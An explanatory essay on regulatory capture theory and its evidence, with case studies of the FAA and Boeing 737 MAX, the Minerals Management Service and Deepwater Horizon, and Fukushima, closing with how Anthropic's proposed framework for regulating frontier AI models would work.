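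An agency can update technical standards quickly only if it can adopt new versions without a full rulemaking. In September 2026 the NRC was still working on a rule to adopt a 2018 engineering standard for reactor safety systems. The law on baby products has a better process. When ASTM, the private standards organisation, revises its crib specification, the new version automatically becomes the federal standard after 180 days unless the CPSC objects. An AI law could copy this, but doing so would give a great deal of power to whoever writes the private standard.

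## How industries gain influence over their regulators

A company that helps write the standard for its own products can write one that suits it. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries often go further and seek regulation because it is profitable. He claimed that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, which is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. People now call this capture theory, although the paper never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

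### Four favours

A government can force people to pay money or stop doing something, which no company can do. Stigler listed four ways an industry can profit from this power.

The simplest benefit an industry can seek from government is a subsidy. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, even for flights that carried no mail. But a subsidy attracts new companies, which then claim a share of it, so an industry often prefers rules that keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler cited evidence that the federal agency that insures bank deposits had used its power over new banks to cut the rate at which they opened by 60%.

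An industry may also want the government to hold back substitutes for its product, as butter producers wanted with margarine, or to support things that people use with it, as airlines wanted with airports. Finally, it may want the government to fix prices. Even if trucking is closed to newcomers, the existing companies can compete away their profits by adding trucks, so they need a minimum price as well.

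Stigler used U.S. limits on oil imports to show why industries prefer rules to cash. The limits cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with anyone who built a new refinery.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

The oil quotas' $5 billion cost came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. Learning how the quotas worked and how one's representative had voted on them would have taken more than $25 worth of time, and a single vote would hardly have changed the result. An oil company with millions of dollars at stake had good reason to pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. A politician who refused favours to ten industries would face determined opposition from all of them, while most of the voters who benefited would never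 notice.

A small group is also easier to organise. Every company in an industry gains from successful lobbying, even if it contributed nothing, so an industry with thousands of members may struggle to raise the money. Stigler admitted he could offer only plausible conjectures about this, including that concentrated industries can invest more in political campaigns.

He also did not think that the biggest companies get everything they want. The government gave the smallest refineries import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%. Small companies have political allies too, so captured regulation does not always favour the largest companies.

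### Trucks, vets and airlines

Stigler tested the theory on truck weights, which every state limited by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking business from the railways, mainly over short distances. If the railways had influenced the limits, states where they carried freight only a short way should have had the strictest ones. Stigler fitted this equation for four-wheel trucks to data from 48 states:

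weight limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × rail haul + 0.2641 × good roads

The weight limit is in thousands of pounds, farm trucks are counted per 1,000 farm workers, the average rail haul is in miles, and good roads are the percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit 2,870 pounds higher, as the theory predicts. States with more farm trucks also had higher limits, which Stigler attributed to the power of farmers.

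The equation accounted for about half of the variation between states. A similar equation for six-wheel trucks, covering 46 states, accounted for only a quarter. Stigler wrote that all three variables were statistically significant, but road quality was not significant for the larger trucks.

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-wrote the study of FDA deadlines, has pointed out another explanation, which Carrigan and Coglianese report in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In a thinly populated state, railways have to carry goods further, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore have produced the same pattern. But neither population density nor safety can explain the law in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served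 two or more and so competed with trains.

Stigler's other test used the years in which states began to license 11 occupations, including barbers, dentists and embalmers. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had many members and they were concentrated in cities, where they could organise more easily. Of the 22 effects he estimated, nine were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. He called the results "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese note that states might also have introduced licences first where customers most needed protection from incompetent practitioners.

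That explanation works less well for vets. States with more livestock per rural resident licensed vets later, although they presumably needed competent vets most. Stigler's theory fits better, because livestock farmers were an organised group of customers who could resist paying more.

Stigler's most striking example was the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which investigated accidents and controlled entry to the airline business. From its creation in 1938 until Stigler wrote in 1971, it allowed no new trunk airlines, the carriers on the main long-distance routes. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, former White House regulatory official Susan Dudley adds that flights between states cost much more per mile than flights within a state, which the CAB did not regulate.

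All three examples involve control over prices or competition. The CAB did not need to limit the number of airlines to prevent crashes, and the FAA had taken over safety rules in 1958. A safety regulator has fewer opportunities to do an industry this kind of favour, but if products need its approval, it can refuse a newcomer's.

### Peltzman's compromise

If Stigler was right, it is puzzling that regulated industries do not always charge as much as a monopoly would. Sam Peltzman, who had been Stigler's student, offered an explanation in 1976. In Peltzman's model, the regulator wants political support from both consumers and the industry, and chooses the price p that maximises

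M(p, π)

where M is political support and π is the industry's profit, which depends on the price. Support falls when consumers pay more and rises when the industry earns more. The regulator keeps raising the price until the support lost from consumers by another $1 increase equals the support gained from the industry.

Suppose each airline seat costs $20 to provide and 100 − p thousand people will fly at a fare of p dollars. Suppose also that a dollar of profit wins the regulator three times as much support as a dollar of benefit to passengers, where a passenger's benefit is the most they would have paid minus the fare.

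| Fare | Industry profit | Benefit to passengers | Support (3 × profit + benefit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (monopoly) | $1.60m | $0.80m | 5.60 |
| $52 | $1.54m | $1.15m | 5.76 |
| $20 (cost) | $0 | $3.20m | 3.20 |

The regulator's best choice is a fare of $52. Even a regulator this biased does not choose the monopoly fare, because a small cut from that fare barely reduces the industry's profits and benefits passengers a lot. The same reasoning should apply to safety. A rule slightly stricter than the most profitable level of danger would barely reduce an industry's profits, so even a heavily influenced regulator would probably require some improvement.

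### Paying for silence

The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in 1991 how capture can depend on hidden information. Their model has a legislature, an agency that works for it, and a company that knows more about its own costs than either of them.

Suppose the legislature wants a company to build something that will cost either $70 million or $100 million, and only the company knows which. The agency investigates and finds proof that the cost is $70 million. If it reports this, the legislature pays $70 million. If it keeps quiet, the legislature pays $100 million to be sure the work gets done, and the company keeps the extra $30 million. The company would therefore give the agency's officials up to $30 million in favours for their silence.

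The legislature could outbid the company by rewarding officials who report what they find. If a well-paid job years later is worth only half as much to the officials as it costs the company, a reward of $15 million would be enough. The legislature could instead reduce the amount at stake, for example by paying the company's audited costs rather than a fixed price. The company would then gain less from the officials' silence, but it would also have less reason to keep its costs down.

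In safety regulation, the hidden fact might be a test result showing that a product is dangerous. The company benefits greatly from an official's silence if nobody else can find out, but very little if an independent laboratory is about to run the same test.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Capture can happen without secret favours. The economist Bruce Yandle named one common kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists campaigned for the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, quietly supported them because they closed legal competitors for the day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

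Dudley suggests that car manufacturers were acting as "bootleggers" (supporters of a regulation who stand to profit from it) when they joined President Obama in 2009 to endorse stricter fuel-economy standards, which spared them differing state rules and put foreign competitors at a disadvantage.

A rule can benefit the public even if a company profits from it. In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a company that already fits a safety device and wants the government to make its cheaper rivals do the same. The company's motive is selfish, but the rule might still save enough lives to be worth its cost. The company's interest in the rule is a reason to check the public-interest argument for it more carefully.

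### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it deals with. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) measures its effect on officials at the US Patent and Trademark Office. The study links more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The firms are mostly law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at a firm on as much as $160,000.

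Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They could not have done this by choosing easy cases, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each group of specialists. The patents they granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Citations are a common measure of quality, so the examiners probably approved some applications they should have refused or narrowed.

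Admiration for a firm's work does not fully explain why patent examiners favour the firms they later join. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that these examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in their eventual employer's postal district, where they might also have hoped to work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the office did not.

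Tabakovic and Wollmann's results on patent examiners may not apply to every agency. They cite research that found no sign of capture among bank examiners. Other research found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission preferred to hire its harsher prosecutors. An official can impress a future employer by being good at the job, and someone who has been tough on an industry may know best how to defend it. Patent examiners also have unusual freedom, because busy supervisors approve most of their decisions without looking closely, and a bad patent does not cause an accident that investigators will trace back to them.

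Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding that governments should ban officials from taking industry jobs. A ban could discourage talented people from joining the agency, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. A long ban might leave an agency that needs rare technical skills with no experts.

People who have worked in government are fairly uncommon at the top of large companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives of the 500 leading listed companies in America, or 7.7%, had previously worked in government. Only 128 had moved within the same sector, and few or none came from the FAA or the Environmental Protection Agency. But these figures leave out everyone below the top, so they would not include a patent examiner who joined a law firm or an FAA engineer who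 took a mid-level job at an aircraft manufacturer.

### Data, outlook and pressure

An agency that depends on a company's data, as the FDA does, sees the product largely as the company presents it. Some agencies go further and let company employees carry out checks on the agency's behalf, as the FAA did with Boeing. Dependence on company data does not always lead to capture. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, recognised that the studies submitted for thalidomide were inadequate and held up its approval. An agency is in a weaker position if its staff cannot recognise a poor study or cannot hold up the product until a better one arrives.

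Regulators may also come to think like the people they regulate. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the older the commission became, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

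Sunstein uses "epistemic capture" to describe regulators who believe something false or incomplete because of whom they listen to. This is hard to distinguish from learning. An official who spends years with aircraft engineers and comes to agree with them about wing design has probably become better at the job. The danger is greater when the official also comes to share their views on how much risk the public should accept, because engineers have no special authority on that question.

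Companies can also pressure an agency directly or through politicians. A regulator that wants to serve the public may still back down if a company threatens a long lawsuit or has friends on the committee that sets the agency's budget. Lobbying can be open, and some of it provides useful information. It becomes a problem when only one side can afford it, as in the fights over new rules that McGarity described.

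### How to prove capture

Accusations of capture are much easier to make than to prove. Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They say that anyone who alleges it should

- explain what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence or argument could refute
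- show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended the change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

People disagree about what the public interest requires. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging it by the laws that Congress has passed. This is practical, but it cannot detect capture of Congress itself. In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, the business scholar Karthik Ramanna doubts that anyone can measure capture reliably, because people's politics affect what they count as the public interest and companies that pay bribes rarely leave evidence.

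The last requirement is very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the CAB comes closest to meeting all three, but even there they call the proof "elusive". The patent study does not clearly meet them either. It shows that examiners favoured future employers, but the firms may never have asked for favours or hired anyone as a reward. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that a tacit understanding, or just a social norm, would look the same in their data. The harm to the public is the same whether or not anyone intended it, so a legislature would be wise to act on evidence that falls short of this standard, which is more useful for deciding whether to accuse someone.

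Large companies can do well under regulation without having captured the regulator, though people often infer capture from their success. Carpenter showed in 2004 that an unbiased regulator could approve products from established companies faster, because it has more data on their past products and is therefore less uncertain about the next one. A new company would then wait longer, as it would if its rivals had influenced the regulator.

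### Capture that blocks rivals and capture that weakens rules

Stigler worried about regulation that keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss distinguish this from what they call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets the government to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. They think most recent complaints about capture are of this second type. Companies also agree more easily on weakening regulation, because every company in an industry saves money when inspections become less frequent, while a barrier to entry may divide the companies inside it from those outside.

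Critics of AI companies mostly accuse them of seeking rules that would keep out rivals. Under corrosive capture, the law would stay the same while the agency accepted weaker tests, granted more exemptions or let deadlines pass. The remedy would be to strengthen the agency. Abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) removed barriers to new airlines, but abolishing a safety agency that companies had weakened would free them from its remaining requirements.

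Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. On Simons and colleagues' estimate, federal car safety standards would still be worth far more than they cost even if car makers had blocked half of the good they could have done. To defeat the case for a regulator, a critic would therefore have to show that industry influence outweighs the agency's benefits.

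### When industries lose

Soon after Stigler's paper appeared, the government began to deregulate some of the industries that had been his best examples. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on airline regulation in 1975, Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978, and the Civil Aeronautics Board later closed. Trucking followed, although truckers and their union had a great deal to lose.

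As a White House economist in 1970 and 1971, Peltzman worked on an earlier plan to deregulate railways and trucking. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called a meeting and explained that most members had truckers and a branch of the union in their districts. That ended the plan. A few years later, as president, Ford told his advisers to make the same reform their highest priority.

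By then, Peltzman explains in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, high inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and a bankrupt railway was costing Congress billions. This can fit the 1976 model as a change in M, with consumers' support counting for more. But nobody measured M beforehand, and if M can be adjusted afterwards to explain both regulation and deregulation, the model does not predict much.

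Environmental and safety laws are harder for Stigler's theory to explain. Industries fought the environmental laws of the 1970s, and Carpenter notes that drug companies had fought the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 just as hard. Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, calls Stigler's general claim "a kind of fairy tale". One of his counterexamples is the 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. Manufacturers strongly opposed the rule, which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein has an interest in defending the work of regulators, but the opposition to these rules is documented.

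Drug companies lose money for every month that a drug waits for approval, so the complaint that the FDA is too slow is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it serves them. An agency can perform badly for reasons unrelated to capture.

Peltzman now accepts that Stigler overstated the theory of regulatory capture. In an essay quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he argues that industries usually resist the creation of a new regulator but, once it exists, play a large part in what it does. Large companies may even gain from a law they opposed. Peltzman's examples are the FDA's requirements for new drugs and the bank rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, both of which burden small firms more than large ones.

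This version fits the evidence better than the original, and it suggests that an AI company's attitude to a proposed law is a poor guide to how the regulator would behave ten years later. A regulator of frontier AI would deal with only a handful of companies, all with enormous sums at stake and competing to hire the same few experts. Environmental officials, by contrast, hear from many industries that disagree with one another. Public attention would probably be high just after the law passed and then fade if nothing went wrong, while the companies would keep sending lawyers and engineers to every meeting.

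## What went wrong when inspectors relied on the companies they inspected

The FAA relies heavily on company employees to carry out official checks, a practice called delegation. Federal law lets the agency delegate work such as approving new aircraft designs and certifying components. In 2005 it created a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) to standardise its supervision of the companies that do this work, according to *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, the summary of a government audit. In the audit itself, the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015), counted about 80 such organisations.

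A manufacturer's engineers know a new aircraft better than anyone in government, and they already have the test data. To repeat their work, the FAA would have to recruit far more engineers from the same few companies, and airlines would wait longer for new aircraft. Under delegation, a Boeing engineer can approve part of a Boeing design on the FAA's behalf. The weakness is that Boeing pays this engineer and decides on promotions.

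FAA staff can review the novel and dangerous parts of a design themselves and delegate the routine ones. But they must understand the design to tell which parts are which, and much of what they know about it comes from the manufacturer. A joint report by government and industry recommended in 2012 that the FAA expand the delegation programme, but the 2015 audit found that the agency had no thorough way of working out how many people it needed to supervise it.

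### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to it without expensive simulator training. The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail.

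Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS would work only at high speed and would tilt the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended the system to low speeds and let it tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees. MCAS could repeat this movement and relied on a single sensor, so one fault could keep forcing the nose down.

The inspector general later found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Another audit, described by airfreight.news, found that the FAA lacked the expertise and staff to supervise the company employees who approved parts of the aircraft on its behalf.

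Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. FAA staff then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

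The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, blames the aircraft's two crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the conflicts of interest of Boeing employees who represented the FAA as one of the report's five main themes. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system needed repair.

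### How Boeing got its powers back

In December 2020, Congress passed a reform law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say over which employees may act on its behalf, and limits the delegation of new critical features until the agency has examined the assumptions behind them. An expert panel set up under the law made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

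Boeing employees had been approving designs and also issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA took back the job of issuing certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Factory workers had removed the panel's four bolts during a repair and not put them back. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) blames Boeing for training and supervising its workers poorly, and the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix a recurring problem that the agency knew about.

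The FAA had been certifying every new MAX itself since 2019, so delegation of the final check cannot explain this failure. Its inspectors presumably missed the problem with the bolts because the cabin wall covered them. Extra audits had not helped either. The Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported that the FAA had exceeded its required number of factory audits from 2021 to 2023, but the inspector general doubted whether those audits could show that Boeing was following the rules.

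The FAA never ended Boeing's delegation programme as a whole. In 2022 it renewed the programme for three years instead of the usual five, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). It renewed it for another three years from June 2025, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*. From September 2025, Boeing employees and FAA inspectors issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA said that both groups had similar findings, and in July 2026 it let Boeing certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again.

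Taking turns was a sensible test, but it could reveal little about hidden defects like the missing bolts, because two inspectors who both miss a defect will agree. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing results. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave a better argument for the change when he said it would free government inspectors to look for defects earlier in manufacturing. An inspector would have been much more likely to notice the missing bolts before workers installed the cabin wall.

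### The agency that sold drilling rights and policed drilling

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated the rig. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue, and enforced safety rules on the same companies.

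MMS had about 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf. The number of inspectors had barely changed since 1985, while the number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water had grown from 65 to 602. The oil industry paid better, so the agency struggled to recruit. When senior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over containing the BP spill, both said they would hire a major oil company, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). At a 2010 House hearing, one speaker complained that the agency had let companies decide how to comply with a requirement, leaving them "essentially on the honor system".

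Inspectors' ties to the companies they regulated appeared to be a worse problem than understaffing. Inspectors at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from those companies. Time's *The Minerals Management Service* quotes their manager explaining that they had known oil workers since childhood and hunted and fished with them. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) adds that MMS granted hundreds of exemptions from its rules and let companies draft regulations that suited them.

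The presidential commission on the spill blamed the structure of MMS, which it wrote had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). The Obama administration split the agency into three parts, one to collect revenue, one to lease the seabed and one to enforce safety.

### Carrigan's argument that capture is too simple

Carrigan (2012) argues in *Structured to Fail*, a Harvard dissertation on regulators with more than one job, that this account of MMS leaves out too much. The most notorious scandal, in which staff took gifts from oil companies and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts, happened in the revenue division in Colorado. That division had little to do with the safety inspectors in the Gulf. The gifts in Lake Charles did involve inspectors, but they stopped in 2007.

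Collecting drilling revenue gave the Minerals Management Service little reason to neglect safety. Congress let the agency fund part of its budget from that revenue, but fixed the amount in advance and well below what the agency collected, so more drilling did not increase its budget.

Carrigan puts more weight on politics. If MMS had held up drilling, it would have been defying both Congress and the public. Congress passed a law in 1995 that waived royalties on many deepwater leases, and in 2006 it ordered MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Carrigan found in *Reform in Real Time* that MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009. In 1990 Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that the environment mattered more than economic growth,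 but by early 2010 growth was ahead by 15 percentage points.

This is persuasive about MMS, but it doesn't clear the oil industry, which supported the push for more drilling. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, an industry that gets Congress to weaken a regulator has still captured regulation. Judging by the polls, Congress might have favoured drilling even without the lobbying, and nobody can say how much difference the lobbying made.

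Carrigan also found that the break-up changed little. The revenue division had always worked separately. The new leasing and safety bureaus kept the same computer system and stayed in the same New Orleans office, where a senior official expected staff to "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Officials had identified 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other. New drilling and workplace safety rules, issued in the months after the spill, probably changed practices on the rigs more than the break-up did.

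In July 2026 the Trump administration recombined offshore leasing and safety regulation in a single agency. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that created the agency, keeps revenue collection separate and promises less duplication. It states that reviews of the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly blamed the companies rather than the structure of the former Minerals Management Service, but it omits the presidential commission's criticism. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists say the merger reverses key reforms. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), says it reflects a long-discussed effort to improve efficiency, not pressure from the oil industry.

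If Carrigan is right, the merger itself will matter less than its critics fear. They have more reason to worry about the order's statement that the new structure will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Carrigan blames this kind of political pressure for the weakness of MMS.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

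In 2012, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the nuclear safety agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power, but the agency had not made the company act. TEPCO had much more expertise than the officials who supervised it, and used its close relationship with them to weaken or postpone new rules.

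### Telling the causes apart

Capture, a shortage of experts and conflicting duties can each lead an official to approve something dangerous. One way to tell which was the cause is to ask what would have changed the decision.

| Diagnosis | Why officials approve something dangerous | What would probably have changed their decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | They favour the company | Different officials or different incentives |
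| Too few experts | They do not recognise the danger | More engineers and better information |
| Conflicting duties | They must also promote the industry or raise revenue | An agency responsible only for safety |

The approval of MCAS looks mostly like a failure of expertise and information. Officials who do not know that software has become more powerful can approve it in good faith, even if they distrust the manufacturer. The same could happen if a developer changes an AI model after the regulator has tested it. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for letting the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA had its own estimate of the danger. But the agency expected a fix within months and may have honestly misjudged the risk of waiting. The best evidence of capture is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's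 lightning protection.

Even if MMS had been responsible only for safety, it would still have had too few inspectors and a Congress that wanted more drilling. All three diagnoses fit Fukushima, where the regulator's parent ministry promoted nuclear power, the regulator's own staff knew less than TEPCO's, and TEPCO took advantage of both. The causes can also reinforce one another, since an official who can't judge a design has to trust somebody, and the company's engineers are usually the ones available.

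### Remedies and the evidence for them

When an agency must both promote a technology and regulate its safety, the usual response is to give the two duties to separate agencies. Congress did this in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a research agency that took over promotion. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

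Japan created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it. This shows that a separate agency can say no to a powerful industry, although the Japanese public had also become far more worried about nuclear power.

Carrigan compared 144 federal agencies using the scores that the White House budget office gave government programmes between 2002 and 2008 for how well they met their goals. The 38 regulators that had other jobs too averaged 47.9 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for all the other agencies. The gap remained after Carrigan accounted for each agency's budget and political leaning.

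The scores measure how well agencies met their official goals, which is not the same as safety. Governments may also combine jobs when the work is unusually complicated. The mixed agencies did about as badly at their other work (48.2) as at regulation (49.0). If officials had been sacrificing safety to promote an industry or raise money, they should have done better at promotion and fundraising than at regulation.

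Separating responsibilities between agencies also causes problems. Before 1982, two agencies managed offshore leasing and drilling, and a congressional committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Congress and others supported creating MMS partly to end them.

MMS's recruiting problems suggest that higher pay would help with a shortage of experts. It might also reduce favouritism by making private-sector jobs less tempting. The patent examiners studied by Tabakovic and Wollmann were most generous to law firms when the firms were hiring. This evidence is indirect. FAA engineers would also still have needed to be told about the change to MCAS, however well they were paid.

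Limits on officials moving to industry work only if they are enforced. MMS had such limits, but Carrigan recounts how three senior officials deliberately avoided learning the rules when they arranged consulting contracts for two retired colleagues. These limits also would not have helped at Lake Charles, where most of the inspectors had come from the oil industry. A ban on hiring from industry would have been worse. Elizabeth Birnbaum, a former director of MMS, testified that no school teaches how a drilling rig works, so an inspector has to learn on one.

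Public records could reduce both ignorance and secret favours. If Boeing had published every major change to its flight-control software, pilots and foreign regulators could have asked about MCAS before anyone died. Pilots would probably have been interested, because many were angry when they learned about the system after the Lion Air crash, though their anger did not prevent the second crash. Companies would object to publishing trade secrets, and a disclosure rule would have to be enforced. In 2024 the inspector general found that Boeing was not giving the FAA enough detail about complaints of pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and that the FAA had not insisted on more.

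A government could also appoint an official advocate to argue for the public when only the industry can afford lawyers and engineers. Many American states have advocates who can examine an electricity company's accounts and argue for lower bills. Governments have much less experience with safety advocates, who would compete with the regulator for the same scarce experts. An advocate might have challenged the hundreds of exemptions that MMS granted to oil companies, but could hardly have objected to the expansion of MCAS, which Boeing and the FAA never discussed in public.

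## How an approval requirement for frontier AI models would work

Most of the AI regulator designs available to legislators do not include an approval requirement. The most detailed is the *Advanced AI Framework* from Anthropic (2026), a company the regulator would oversee. Anthropic published it in June together with the essay in which Amodei called for an agency like the FAA. The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a new model without anyone's permission, and the agency could intervene only if it found one of four violations.

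### Anthropic's framework

The framework would apply only to developers that meet both its compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and its company-size test. A company that earned $400 million a year from AI and spent $900 million on AI research would be exempt, however dangerous its model was.

Developers would test their own models in four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a summary of the results whenever they released a significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. They would have 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident.

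Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to start hiring an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models, question the developer, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature supply of such evaluators.

The agency could act if

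- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

The regulator could fine a developer for a violation or stop it from releasing further models until it had corrected the violation. The regulator could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases.

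The framework also offers legislators several ways to prevent abuse of these powers. The agency might have to ask a court to impose each penalty. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly. The agency might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of a model's risk.

That last safeguard would make it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured company, but it would restrict honest officials too. Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide because she thought Merrell's evidence was poor. An AI official with similar doubts could object that the evaluator had been rushed, but could not object that a qualified evaluator with plenty of time had reasoned badly. Legislators could drop this safeguard and keep the others.

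### What Amodei added in November

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei now wants from legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, test frontier models, and the government can block a model's release, training or internal use.
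3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A waiting period keeps a much more capable new model out of research on its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

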